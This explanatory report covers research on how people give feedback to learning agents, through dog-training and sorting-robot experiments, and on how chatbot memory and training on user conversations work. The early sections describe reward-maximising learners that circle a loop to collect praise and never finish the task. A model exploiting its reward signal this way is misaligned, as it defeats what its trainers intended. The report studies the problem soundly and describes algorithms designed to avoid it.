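To see why this matters, consider a dog on the last tile before the house. It can go in for a reward of 1, which ends the day's training. Or it can turn down into the garden, take two scoldings of −0.5, and collect four praises of +0.5 on its way back to the same tile. With a discount of 0.95 per step, one round is worth:

−0.5 − 0.475 + 0.451 + 0.429 + 0.407 + 0.387 ≈ 0.70

Each further round is worth 0.95⁶, or about 0.735, times the one before. Circling for ever is therefore worth 0.70 ÷ (1 − 0.735), or about 2.64, and a reward-maximising dog will never go home. The result depends on how patient the dog is:

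| What the dog does | Discount 0.95 | Discount 0.90 | Discount 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes in at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Circles once, then goes in | 1.43 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Circles for ever | 2.64 | 0.95 | −0.13 |

An action-signalling dog would go straight in without turning into the garden. It learns from the scolding that the turn was wrong, and later praise for rejoining the path does not change that.

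About nine in ten participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, which suggests they did not think dogs too short-sighted to find the loop worthwhile. The result also does not depend on mixing words with biscuits and shocks. In a 2019 follow-up with 80 people, half could use only physical rewards and punishments and half only words. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

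In the 2015 analysis, 17 people gave feedback based roughly on whether each move was correct, but another 17 rewarded the dog whenever it was on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. The second kind of feedback creates an easier loop, since the dog can earn treats by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that would have suited a learner that maximises reward.

People may teach this way because it works on other people. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. He keeps writing them after he graduates and the mentor no longer reads his work, because he took the praise as information about good writing. If he had written that way only to earn praise, he would have stopped.

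### Tracking the dog without knowing how it learns

In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days" of up to six moves each. The researchers had fixed every move in advance. The dog's chance of making the right move was zero on days one and two, 55% on day three, and 90% on days four and five. It made no mistakes on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the loop through the garden, and 24 of the 37 people still gave the loop a net reward.

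After each day, participants rated the dog's ability. Their ratings followed its actual policy closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. The dog mostly got better, though, so even someone who ignored it and raised the rating by the same amount every day would have achieved a correlation of about 0.92 over the first seven days. Participants' ratings of how much the dog had improved since the day before are a harder test. The 2015 paper gives a correlation of 0.85 for these, but the 2019 paper gives only 0.44 for the same experiment. People could therefore tell roughly how good the dog was, but they could tell less reliably when it had changed.

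The participants were wrong about why the dog changed. All 37 thought it was at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, with an average rating of 3.45 out of 5, and all rated themselves better than average at training it. Like the people who tested the random mood meter, they saw a response where there was none. Their mistake is easier to excuse, since the dog did improve while they were training it and they couldn't compare it with a dog that got no feedback. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which studies people who give feedback to AI agents, points out that researchers have studied whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy much less than how agents learn from it.

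Asking people directly how a learner works produces a similar split. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. Participants' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose as the robots improved, and they noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead of the other early on and behind it later.

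Observers' explanations of how the robots learned were much vaguer. They wrote that a robot learned "through trial and error", by practising, or by remembering where the vases were. These answers are loosely correct, since both robots did learn by trial and error from rewards. But only eight of the 1,105 statements explicitly mentioned a machine-learning mechanism, even though participants had just read a short introduction to this kind of learning. *Grounding Insight* (2026), which reanalyses the same answers, finds that observers often mistook exploration for random behaviour or a failure to learn. They seemed to equate learning with visible success, although such robots often learn most while they appear to be failing.

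### Dogs that learned from the feedback

The loop in the first two experiments could have been an oversight. A teacher might believe that dogs maximise reward and still not notice that six decisions add up to a bad incentive. Even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake, according to the 2019 paper. If the loop was an oversight, teachers should change their feedback after seeing a dog exploit it.

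Ho and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 180 people each. Each participant trained one of six learning algorithms for ten days of up to ten moves each, and this time the feedback changed the learner's behaviour. Two of the algorithms were action-signalling and four were reward-maximising. Of those four, two learned the value of each move by trial and error, and two used a map of the garden to plan ahead. The third experiment replaced the dog with a virtual four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

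People taught all six algorithms to stay on the path, but the action-signalling learners were much more likely to complete the task. The reward-maximising ones tended to wander along the path collecting praise without finishing. The two that planned ahead were more capable than the two that learned by trial and error but generally harder to teach, because they were better at finding ways to collect praise.

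In simulations, all six algorithms eventually learned the task from a teacher who gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path and punished only entering the garden or walking backwards. Human teachers could have moved towards this approach by giving less praise for the steps along the way. They did not reduce this praise any more for reward-maximising learners than for the others. In the first of the three experiments, they even gave slightly more praise to the algorithms that planned ahead.

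This is better evidence than the fixed dog provides, because here the learner's behaviour contained clues about its update rule. A dog that repeatedly walks up to the door and turns away behaves as if it wants the praise more than the house. The researchers recorded participants' feedback but not their reasoning, so they cannot rule out that some participants noticed this but did not know what to do about it. Participants had at most 100 moves to work it out, and they did not find the remedy in that time.

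Teachers give less praise once a learner knows the task, which makes the loop less rewarding. In another experiment in the 2019 paper, a dog whose moves were fixed in advance followed the path perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. Participants' feedback over the loop then totalled only +0.19 on average, which was not reliably different from zero. But they still praised individual steps along the path, so other loops could have remained rewarding. The reduction in praise would also come too late for a reward-maximising dog, which starts circling before it masters the task.

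### When the same step earns praise and blame

Another problem with the action-signalling model is that it assumes a step is right or wrong whatever the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers described each dog as "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took a long way round, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

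Each dog did what its label implied for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the long way round. The researchers compared people's feedback on the first step of that round across the three groups, on a scale from −50 to 50. On average, people rewarded the dog that had been bad and punished the other two for the same step, so their feedback did not depend only on that action.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage:

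A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then continuing with the learner's current behaviour, and V(*s*) is the average value of the actions it currently takes in *s*. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose that crossing the green tiles is worth 2 points, the long way round 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The table compares the advantage of taking the long way round with the feedback people gave.

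| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the long way round | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +4 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | −4 | −10.8 |

The advantage explains why people praise a bad dog and punish a good one for the same step, but it doesn't explain their feedback to the alright dog well. That dog did what it always did, so it should have received no feedback, yet people punished it. They may have been judging it against how much they thought it should have improved by then. Whatever the reason, their feedback depended on the dog's current policy, which people can judge fairly well.

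### Praise for what comes next

People may also use a reward to point to something the learner has not done yet. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable robots*, questioned whether rewards from people mean what standard reinforcement learning assumes. Their evidence came from a game in which players train a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) describe the game in detail in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*.

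The 18 players could not tell Sophie what to do, but they could send positive or negative messages at any time, and could click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions called these messages feedback, yet 15 of the 18 players sent positive messages about an empty bowl or tray while Sophie was facing the shelf it sat on. An empty bowl or tray sitting on a shelf is not a step in making a cake, so these messages make no sense as feedback. The players probably meant "pick that up". Sophie's algorithm could not interpret the messages that way, and credited the reward to Sophie's last action.

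The players also gave more praise than blame, with praise making up about 70% of messages on average. Most did so from the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some said in interviews that they thought praise worked better. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may also have sent fewer negative messages because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them and seemed to be ignoring the players.

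In other respects, these players did better than Ho's dog trainers at working out how the learner updated. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements, which is accurate because the effects of its learning tended to show only when it restarted after a failure. Many also stopped clicking on objects after a while because this "did not seem to be working". They were right, since the algorithm treated those messages like any others.

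This is the best evidence in these studies that people can infer part of an update rule from interaction alone, but it comes mostly from interviews, and some of the players were not lay users. On average, the players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7. All but one also managed to teach the task. Sophie maximised reward but gave less weight to later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.75. As the earlier table shows, a dog with that discount factor would have no reason to circle the garden, so players may never have faced the problem that Ho's participants failed to solve.

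### Fitting the algorithm to the teacher

If people consistently teach in a way that leads a reward-maximiser to learn the wrong behaviour, designers can build a different learner instead of retraining the people. TAMER, an early example, learns to predict a trainer's feedback and picks the action with the best predicted feedback at that moment. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) justify this focus on immediate feedback by arguing that a trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences when she judges it. Because TAMER does not look ahead to future praise, it will not repeat a cycle of actions just because their total reward is positive. A dog that worked this way would go home, because it would expect a reward of 1 for doing so and a scolding of −0.5 for entering the garden.

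TAMER still treats the right feedback for an action as fixed, which causes trouble when a trainer gives less praise as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and they taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER had counted the single reward as a lower rating than the many earlier ones, so staying still now had a lower value than driving forward.

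Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an advantage. Its basic update rule is:

Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) ÷ π(*s*, *a*)

The numbers θ determine the learner's behaviour, and Δθ is the change to them. The learning rate α sets the size of each step, *f* is the feedback, and π(*s*, *a*) is the learner's current probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. ∇ marks the direction in which changing θ would make that action more likely. Any praise, however faint, therefore makes the action more likely, and any punishment makes it less likely. Silence leaves θ unchanged, so a trainer can stop praising a habit without the learner losing it. She can also praise a mediocre action when it is an improvement and punish it later.

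People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore had COACH apply feedback to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and spread some of it over the moments before that. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each with COACH, but learned only the three simpler ones with TAMER. Because the trainer was one of the researchers, this shows that the algorithm can work with an expert, but not that lay users would succeed with it.

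The idea that human feedback is not an ordinary reward has since become standard. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the central theoretical contribution of this line of research. Lay users benefit because they can teach as they naturally would, without knowing the update rule.

She still needs a reasonable idea of what the learner currently does. The mathematical guarantee that COACH will settle on a good policy (though not necessarily the best one) assumes feedback that reflects how well each action would turn out if the learner then carried on as it currently does. The advantage is one form of such feedback. A trainer cannot see the learner's policy, so she has to estimate it from its actions. COACH also cannot handle praise meant as guidance. If a trainer praised the empty bowl in the hope that the robot would pick it up, COACH would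 strengthen whatever the robot had just been doing. Thomaz and Breazeal handled this separately, by modifying Sophie so that people could direct its attention as well as reward it. They report in their own 2006 paper, also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, that Sophie learned significantly better on several measures in a second study with users.

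## Teaching a robot by demonstration

People who trained a virtual dog could watch its next move and adjust. Someone who teaches a robot by demonstration does the task herself while the robot watches, so she sees only her own behaviour. She may correctly show it where every dish belongs in her kitchen without finding out whether it has learned any of this.

### How a robot infers a preference

One common method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot works backwards from what a person does to what she prefers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, used it for a learner that sorts objects into bins. The learner scores each possible placement:

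R(*s*, *a*) = θ₁φ₁(*s*, *a*) + θ₂φ₂(*s*, *a*) + …

Here *s* is the object and its position, and *a* is the choice of bin. Each φ (phi) is a feature, such as how close the bin is or whether its shape matches the object's. The weights θ measure how much each feature matters to the teacher, and the learner has to infer them. It starts with a probability for every set of weights it can consider and updates them after each example:

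new probability of θ ∝ P(*a* | *s*, θ) × old probability of θ

P(*a* | *s*, θ) ∝ e^(β × R(*s*, *a*))

The second line assumes that the teacher usually picks the bin with the highest score. A larger β (beta) means that the learner expects her to make fewer mistakes.

Suppose there are three bins and the learner is considering two theories. Under theory A, every object goes in the closest bin. Under theory B, which is correct, only objects near the bins go in the closest one, and objects further out go in the bin of the same shape. Under each theory, the right bin scores 1 and the others score 0, and β = 2. The teacher puts an outer object in the bin that matches its shape, which is not the closest one. This choice has a probability of 0.79 under theory B and 0.11 under theory A, so the odds in favour of B rise by a factor of about 7.4.

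If the learner began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of A, three such examples would shift them to about 4 to 1 in favour of B. But twenty examples with inner objects would leave the odds unchanged, because both theories predict the same bin. A teacher who doesn't know that the learner started with a preference for A has no particular reason to choose outer objects.

The teacher could stop and test the robot, but this takes time, and some robots do not learn until the teaching is over. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In one experiment, people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything tended to repeat themselves. In other experiments, the robot did not learn at all, but its scripted gaze and responses led people to exaggerate their movements and change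 their timing, as if their teaching were working.

### Three learners and one sorting task

Huang and colleagues wanted the learner to reveal during the lesson what it had learned. Each time the teacher picked an object, the learner would indicate which bin it expected her to use. They tested this online with 87 people aged 22 to 71, who taught a virtual character to sort two rings of objects into three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and those in the outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Participants passed a quiz on these rules before they began. The researchers asked them to give as few examples as they could while making sure the character learned both rules.

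The researchers assigned each person to one of three kinds of learner:

- **No prior preference.** It gave all 1,024 sets of weights the same probability at the start.
- **A strong wrong preference.** It began with a heavy bias towards putting everything in the closest bin, which is right for the inner ring only.
- **A missing feature.** It had no way to represent shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring.

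Each participant taught their learner twice, first without feedback and then with it. In the second round, the learner moved towards the bin it expected and announced its guess before the object went to the correct bin. The learner moved faster when it was more confident, except in an extra group whose biased learner always moved at the same speed.

The round without feedback always came first. Huang (2019) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, that people who had already seen the feedback would have kept the learner's limitations in mind when teaching without it. Because of this order, some of the improvement in the second round could have come from practice, although practice would not easily explain why one of the learners did worse.

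### Measuring a teacher's mistake

After each round, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the learner had correctly learned each rule. The researchers compared these ratings with the learner's performance, which is the average probability it gave to the correct bin. The difference is the mental model discrepancy:

discrepancy = (rating − 1) ÷ 6 − performance

Suppose a teacher gives a 6 for the outer-ring rule, which converts to 0.83, and the learner's performance on outer objects is 0.40. The discrepancy is +0.43, so she has overestimated the learner's performance. A 2, which converts to 0.17, would be an underestimate, with a discrepancy of −0.23.

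The measure is somewhat crude because it treats agreement with a statement as an estimate of probability. A teacher who correctly realises that the learner is guessing among three bins should give a 1, which converts to 0. The learner will still be right a third of the time, so the teacher's discrepancy is −0.33 even though she has made no mistake. The change in a group's discrepancy when the group gets feedback is therefore more informative than the exact figure.

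| Learner | Effect of feedback on teachers' judgement | Effect of feedback on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| No prior preference | They had underestimated it on both rules, and the discrepancy shrank | No reliable difference |
| Strong wrong preference | No reliable change in the discrepancy | It learned more, and teachers showed it more outer objects |
| Missing feature | They had overestimated it on the outer-ring rule, and the discrepancy shrank | It did worse, although teachers gave it more examples |

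In the first round, what teachers saw on the screen did not depend on which learner they had, so they could not tell the learners apart and could rate them correctly only by luck. This is why they underestimated the most capable learner and overestimated the one that could not represent shape.

Feedback helped people teach the biased learner, even though it did not measurably improve their ratings of the learner. When people saw it put outer objects in the wrong bin, they could respond by showing it more outer objects, which were the examples it needed. Varying the robot's speed to show its confidence added little, since the biased learner did about as well when it always moved at the same speed. Teachers in the constant-speed group found it easier to know when to stop, but they tended to overestimate how well the robot had learned the outer-ring rule.

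Huang and colleagues also simulated teachers who knew exactly how the learner updated after each example, but not what preferences it started with or which features it had. Without feedback, these teachers still significantly overestimated the learner's performance. With feedback, the more sophisticated teachers could estimate it almost perfectly, but they had a short list of possible learners that included the right one, which most people lack.

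### When more examples cannot help

The biased learner in the earlier calculation gave theory B a starting probability of 1% and needed three good examples before theory B overtook theory A. A learner with no concept of shape cannot consider theory B, so the theory's probability is effectively zero. Each update multiplies that zero by some number, so it stays at zero however many examples the teacher gives.

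Without feedback, the teacher cannot find this out during the lesson, because she puts every object in the right bin herself. With feedback, she can see that something is wrong, but not immediately what. The biased learner also sends outer objects to the wrong bin at first, but it improves when she shows it more of them. She can distinguish the two learners from their guesses only by continuing to teach and seeing whether the guesses improve. People did this with the learner that lacked shape, giving it significantly more examples before they realised that it could not learn the rule.

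Their persistence probably made the learner worse. Without shape, it could fit the outer-ring examples only by changing the weights on other features, including the distance to the bin, which it needed for the inner ring. People who received feedback on this learner were also less willing to teach it again, but they ended the lesson with a more accurate idea of what it could do. That accuracy matters if they would put the learner to work instead of teaching it again.

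A robot could look for signs of the problem itself. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that a robot that tracks its uncertainty can still work out which of its theories is most likely without checking whether any of them is right. The paper proposes that the robot also measure how well its best theory explains what the person does, and learn less from her input when the fit is poor. In the sorting task, a learner whose theories leave out shape would find that none of them explained the outer-ring placements well. It could infer that something was missing, but not that it was shape.

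More examples can help if the robot's list of features already includes the one the teacher neglected. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at various distances. Her demonstrations don't show whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. The paper's method finds features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the teacher which ones are uncertain and asks for more examples. In a test with a real robot arm, people gave more informative examples after such a message than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. But the robot can ask about the laptop only because distance to the laptop is already on its list.

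### Reading a robot's gaze

Huang and colleagues wanted a signal for a real robot that would be less disruptive than a virtual character announcing its guess. They had 17 university students teach the same sorting task to a PR2, a two-armed research robot with a movable head. The robot started out wrongly preferring the closest bin. In the second round, when a student picked up an object, the robot turned its head towards the bin where it predicted the object would go. The researchers did not tell the students what the head turn meant.

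Nine of the 17 participants realised that the robot's gaze was related to the rule it had inferred. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to show that it understood. Hardly anyone noticed that the speed of the head movement varied with the robot's confidence.

The nine who understood the gaze showed the robot more outer objects in the second round, and it learned more. They also judged more accurately how well it had learned the inner-ring rule, but not the outer-ring rule, which it had trouble with. The other eight did not improve on any of these measures, but they too reported that the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. Similarly, using AuPair made listeners more confident but no more accurate.

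With only 17 participants, the share of people who would understand such a gaze could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The students who worked out the gaze taught better, but they may have been more attentive teachers anyway, so this is weak evidence that understanding it caused the better teaching. Explaining the gaze in advance might have helped the eight who did not work it out, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

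*Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (Losey, 2025) describes a more direct signal, in which air-filled pads on a robot's arm inflate under the teacher's hands when the robot is uncertain. This signal could show her which parts of a task need more examples. It may be less useful when a feature is missing, because a robot can be confident and wrong. The robot's best guess is easier to check, since the teacher already knows the right answer. Losey also reports that these signals are not worth the effort when people struggle to interpret them or when there is little to gain.

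Researchers have run most tests of teaching by demonstration in laboratories, with a robotics expert present. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which people who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a house, with automated guidance instead of an expert. The researchers will compare how well each person expects the robot to perform with how well it actually performs. Their measure does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so by itself it will not show whether people trust the robot too much.

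### Correcting the teacher's intentions

Feedback can also address the teacher's misconceptions. For example, a person might demonstrate a mistake to show a robot what to avoid, not realizing that the robot treats every demonstration as something to copy. She could tell from the robot's failure that the lesson had gone wrong, but not that she had misunderstood how the robot learns.

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), Richter, Wersing and Vollmer had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. A large language model analysed what the teachers were trying to do, and the system used this analysis to give them feedback on how well their intentions matched the way the robot learned. This feedback worked better than feedback on the robot's performance alone or no feedback, and it reduced misconceptions about how the robot learned.

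This is good evidence that teachers' misconceptions can be corrected, at least for one simulated robot and one game. It is weaker evidence about what people can infer unaided, because the feedback was partly an explanation of the robot, like the lesson that half of AuPair's listeners received. The feedback also depends on designers knowing which intentions suit their robot.

### How people decide what to teach next

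Most experiments allow only one or two ways to teach, so they cannot show what people would do if they had a free choice. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked this of the same 34 people who had described how the cleaning robot and the medicine-pushing robot learned. After each of six videos, participants wrote how they would help the robot to learn the task better. The researchers sorted the 204 answers into a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies:

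| Part of the decision | What it covers | Example from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Something the robot does that prompts the teacher to step in | The arm keeps overshooting |
| Objective | What the teacher wants to change | Slower, more precise movements |
| Signal | How she communicates it | Praise when the robot turns towards the dirt |
| Strategy | Her overall approach | Coaching the robot, or redesigning it |

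A trigger could be a single mistake or a repeated pattern. People also judged the robot against both the task and its own earlier behaviour, much as the dog trainers did when they rewarded a dog that had been performing badly for a mediocre route.

Some participants answered as if the robot could take in facts. One would "let the robot know where the dirt's and vase are", and others would give it a map or a goal. Hilpert and colleagues take this to mean that people think a robot has an internal picture of the world that they can add to. Neither robot could use such information, because both learned only from numerical rewards. In earlier interviews, the team found that an observer could also credit a learner with an aim it didn't have, such as reaching the exit as safely as possible, when its rewards did not include safety.

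Other participants suggested changing the robot or its surroundings, such as adding a sensor to detect large objects, using a clip-like hand to grip the medicine, or having fewer vases in the room. Adding a sensor may be the right solution for a learner that lacks a feature, but a teacher can't do that through an interface that accepts only demonstrations.

The study describes what people say they would do. Nobody taught a robot, so participants never found out whether their suggestions would have worked, and the researchers did not score the suggestions for accuracy. One researcher did most of the sorting of answers into categories, though colleagues reviewed the categories. Participants also knew that the robots were still in training. Someone whose home robot keeps putting things in the wrong bin would first have to suspect that it lacked something, and the answers do not show how often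 people would.

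## Whether a chatbot learns from its conversations

Some of those participants wanted to tell the robot where the dirt was, although neither robot could use the information. A chatbot can use what people tell it, and its next reply usually shows this. It is harder to work out how long the information will affect its replies, whether it will affect replies to other people, and how to reverse the effect.

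Suppose a woman in Melbourne asks a chatbot to convert a recipe to millilitres, and it counts each tablespoon as 15 ml. She types that an Australian tablespoon holds 20 ml, and the chatbot apologises and redoes the conversion. Her correction can take any or all of three routes.

| Route | When the effect appears | Whom it affects | How she can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | In the next reply | Her, in that conversation | Start a new conversation |
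| Memory | In later conversations, when the system treats the correction as relevant | Her | Delete the stored note and every source it could come from |
| Training data | When the company releases a model trained on the conversation, if it ever does | Everyone who uses that model | She can keep her chats out of later training, but cannot remove the correction from a finished model |

### Where the correction goes

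The first route ends with the conversation, but memory lasts longer. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It searches this material only when doing so is likely to improve a response, so the tablespoon note might affect one recipe but not the next. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has a similar feature that is on by default for individual accounts.

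To remove a memory from ChatGPT, the user has to delete both the saved note and the chat in which she made the correction, along with any copy in a file or connected app. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the correction less likely to come up but leaves the original in place. If she turns memory off, her old chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she turns it back on.

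The third route is the only one that can change the model itself. ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This training is on by default for individuals with Free, Plus and Pro accounts, but off by default for business customers (OpenAI, *Data controls in ChatGPT*). Anthropic used to train on Claude chats only if people opted in, but Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that they now have to opt out. Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to a privacy notice reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms.

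Opting out mostly affects future training. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations. Anthropic also stops using stored chats in future training runs, but the data remain in training that has already started and in finished models, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Both companies make exceptions. Rating a ChatGPT reply can make the whole conversation available for training even after a user has opted out, and Anthropic may use chats that its safety systems flag to improve those systems.

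Even with training switched on, OpenAI says only that it "may use" a person's content, so the woman in Melbourne cannot tell whether her correction was ever used to train a model. One message among so many would probably make little difference anyway, but models sometimes memorise strings of text. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who extracted people's names and addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The paper adds that methods for making a trained model forget specific data work poorly on large language models, and that companies had not widely adopted them.

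### Asking again somewhere else

An Australian user who has corrected a chatbot on the size of a tablespoon can partly work out why it later gives the right size by asking again in the same conversation or a new one. In the same conversation, an answer of 20 millilitres shows only that her correction is still in the text. In a new conversation, memory may have carried the correction over. But the model may also have had the Australian size from the start and used the wrong one at first because it had no information about where she lived.

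ChatGPT's temporary chats offer a better test. If she selects "Unpersonalized" before starting one, ChatGPT leaves out her memories and custom instructions. Using the same model, she could ask the same question in ten ordinary new chats and ten temporary ones. She would have to word it so that it didn't reveal where she lived. If ChatGPT answered 20 in nine of the ordinary chats and one of the temporary ones, memory would be the likely cause. This comes close to comparing the same system's replies with and without her history, which a TikTok user cannot do.

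She has no similar way to test whether her chat was used in training. If next year's model gives everyone the right size for an Australian tablespoon, her correction may have contributed, but so may other people's corrections or a cookery website. To find out, she would need a second model trained on everything except her chat.

### What users think memory is

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mostly about memory in ChatGPT. Some thought memory ended with the conversation. Others thought it was continuous training of the shared model. One of them wondered whether the company relabelled old chats and fed them back into the model, and worried that private data would end up there.

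A third group had a more accurate idea of how saved memories work. One participant described a system that picks out the points worth remembering and stores them separately. Many people said they did not know, including one who did AI research but had never used the feature. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people held each view.

The researchers treat the first belief as a misconception, but it would have been correct for ChatGPT before April 2024, when OpenAI introduced saved memories. It is still correct for anyone who turns memory off. One participant who held it also complained that old questions about combustion kept appearing in unrelated material. That would count against the belief only if the questions reappeared in a new conversation, rather than later in the same one.

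People who wrongly think a chatbot keeps nothing after they close the window may reveal things they would not want a company to keep. Others may withhold a fact that would only have gone into notes kept for them alone, because they wrongly think each message goes straight into the shared model.

In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied where people think their information goes. They had 21 people in the United States try to book a hotel with ChatGPT and with Gemini, then draw the flow of data. All 21 left OpenAI out of their picture of ChatGPT. They thought their information went to the chatbot and then to the travel site Expedia. Twelve included Google in their picture of Gemini. Five had privacy concerns about ChatGPT, compared with 20 about Gemini.

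Wang and colleagues consider every mental model in their study incomplete or inaccurate. They did not set out to study learning, and the booking task drew attention to Expedia, whose logo appeared on the screen. Still, the chatbot's developer trains it, and a user whose mental model leaves out the developer may not think of training at all.

Real conversations reveal less about these beliefs. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined 500 programming chats from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no memory between sessions. At least two researchers agreed on a possible misconception in 50 of them. The most common, in 20 chats, was that the chatbot could open web pages. In four chats, the user seemed to assume that the chatbot remembered an earlier session, as when one asked it to redo "the previous programming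 problem you solved".

The researchers put only one chat in a category called "continuous training", which covered requests for the latest version of a software library. Such a request suggests that the user expected the model to have current knowledge, but not necessarily to have learned it from other people's chats. The low numbers do not show that misconceptions about learning are rare, because a person who believes that her chats train the model has little reason to mention it while asking for code. The labels were also uncertain, and researchers who checked a sample agreed with them only moderately.

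### How common the beliefs are

In a poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of respondents thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of retrieval was also the most common explanation among students. The belief matters here because a person can correct or delete a database entry, but no single entry in a model's weights holds a fact such as the size of a tablespoon.

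Many people expect that withdrawing their data will also remove what the model learned from it. Malki and colleagues asked 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a month what would happen if they opted out of training. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop using their data but the model would keep the patterns it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose those patterns, and 10% thought opting out would change nothing. Because there were only three options, some people probably guessed correctly. If everyone who didn't know the answer picked at random, only about 31% knew it.

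The answers about deleting chats were similar. About 47% of respondents correctly said that the model would never lose what it had learned from deleted chats, while 32% expected it to lose this immediately and the other 21% expected that to take days, weeks, months or years.

Elsewhere in the survey, 98% of the same people thought information could stay in a model after someone had deleted the original. Many seem to have accepted this in general without applying it to the delete button.

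About 76% of respondents had heard that companies train models on chats, although the survey began with a definition of training, which may have reminded some of them. Only 29% knew they could opt out, and 7% had done so. Some of those who had not opted out cared little about the issue, since 74% were at most slightly concerned about training.

Awareness looks lower in DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 American adults, which found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and promotes its own chat service as private, so it benefits if people find such results alarming. But its figure is compatible with the British one, because Malki and colleagues asked regular users whether they had heard of the practice, while DuckDuckGo asked a sample that included non-users whether they knew it was the default.

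### Notes that nobody asked for

Zhang's participants wanted a say in what a chatbot remembers. One wanted to "manually control what is added and what is not", and others wanted to approve each memory or receive a warning when a new one replaced an old one. Another participant, however, had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

ChatGPT has saved most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from people who had obtained their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the memories came from an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that".

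This method misses requests that people phrased in other ways, but requested memories would be the majority only if it had missed more than 900 of them.

Even in the conversations where ChatGPT saved something, only about one in eleven of the 22,971 prompts led to a memory. A user trying to work out what triggers a memory would therefore have to explain why most of her prompts didn't. If ChatGPT saved none of her first few personal remarks, she might reasonably conclude that it saves only what she tells it to save.

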